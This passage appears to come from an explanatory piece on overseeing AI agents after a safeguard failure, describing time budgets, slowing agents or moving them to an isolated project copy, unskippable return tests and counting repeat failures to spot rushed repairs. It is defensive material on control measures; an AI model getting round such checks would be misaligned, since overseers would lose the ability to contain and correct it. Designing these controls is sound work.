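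Under the permitted-time formula, the engineer can also legitimately gain time by slowing the agents down. If half an hour of the budget remains and the agents work at half their usual pace, they do half as much extra harm per hour, so the half hour becomes an hour. The company could also move them to an isolated copy of the project, where mistakes are much easier to repair. Either choice should require a recorded reason, and neither should restore any permissions.

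The return test gives further protection if the engineer can't skip it or choose its commands. The company can also count how often a layer fails again within a week of its repair. A high count is a good reason to examine repairs that staff finished just before a deadline, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, since some faults are hard to fix.
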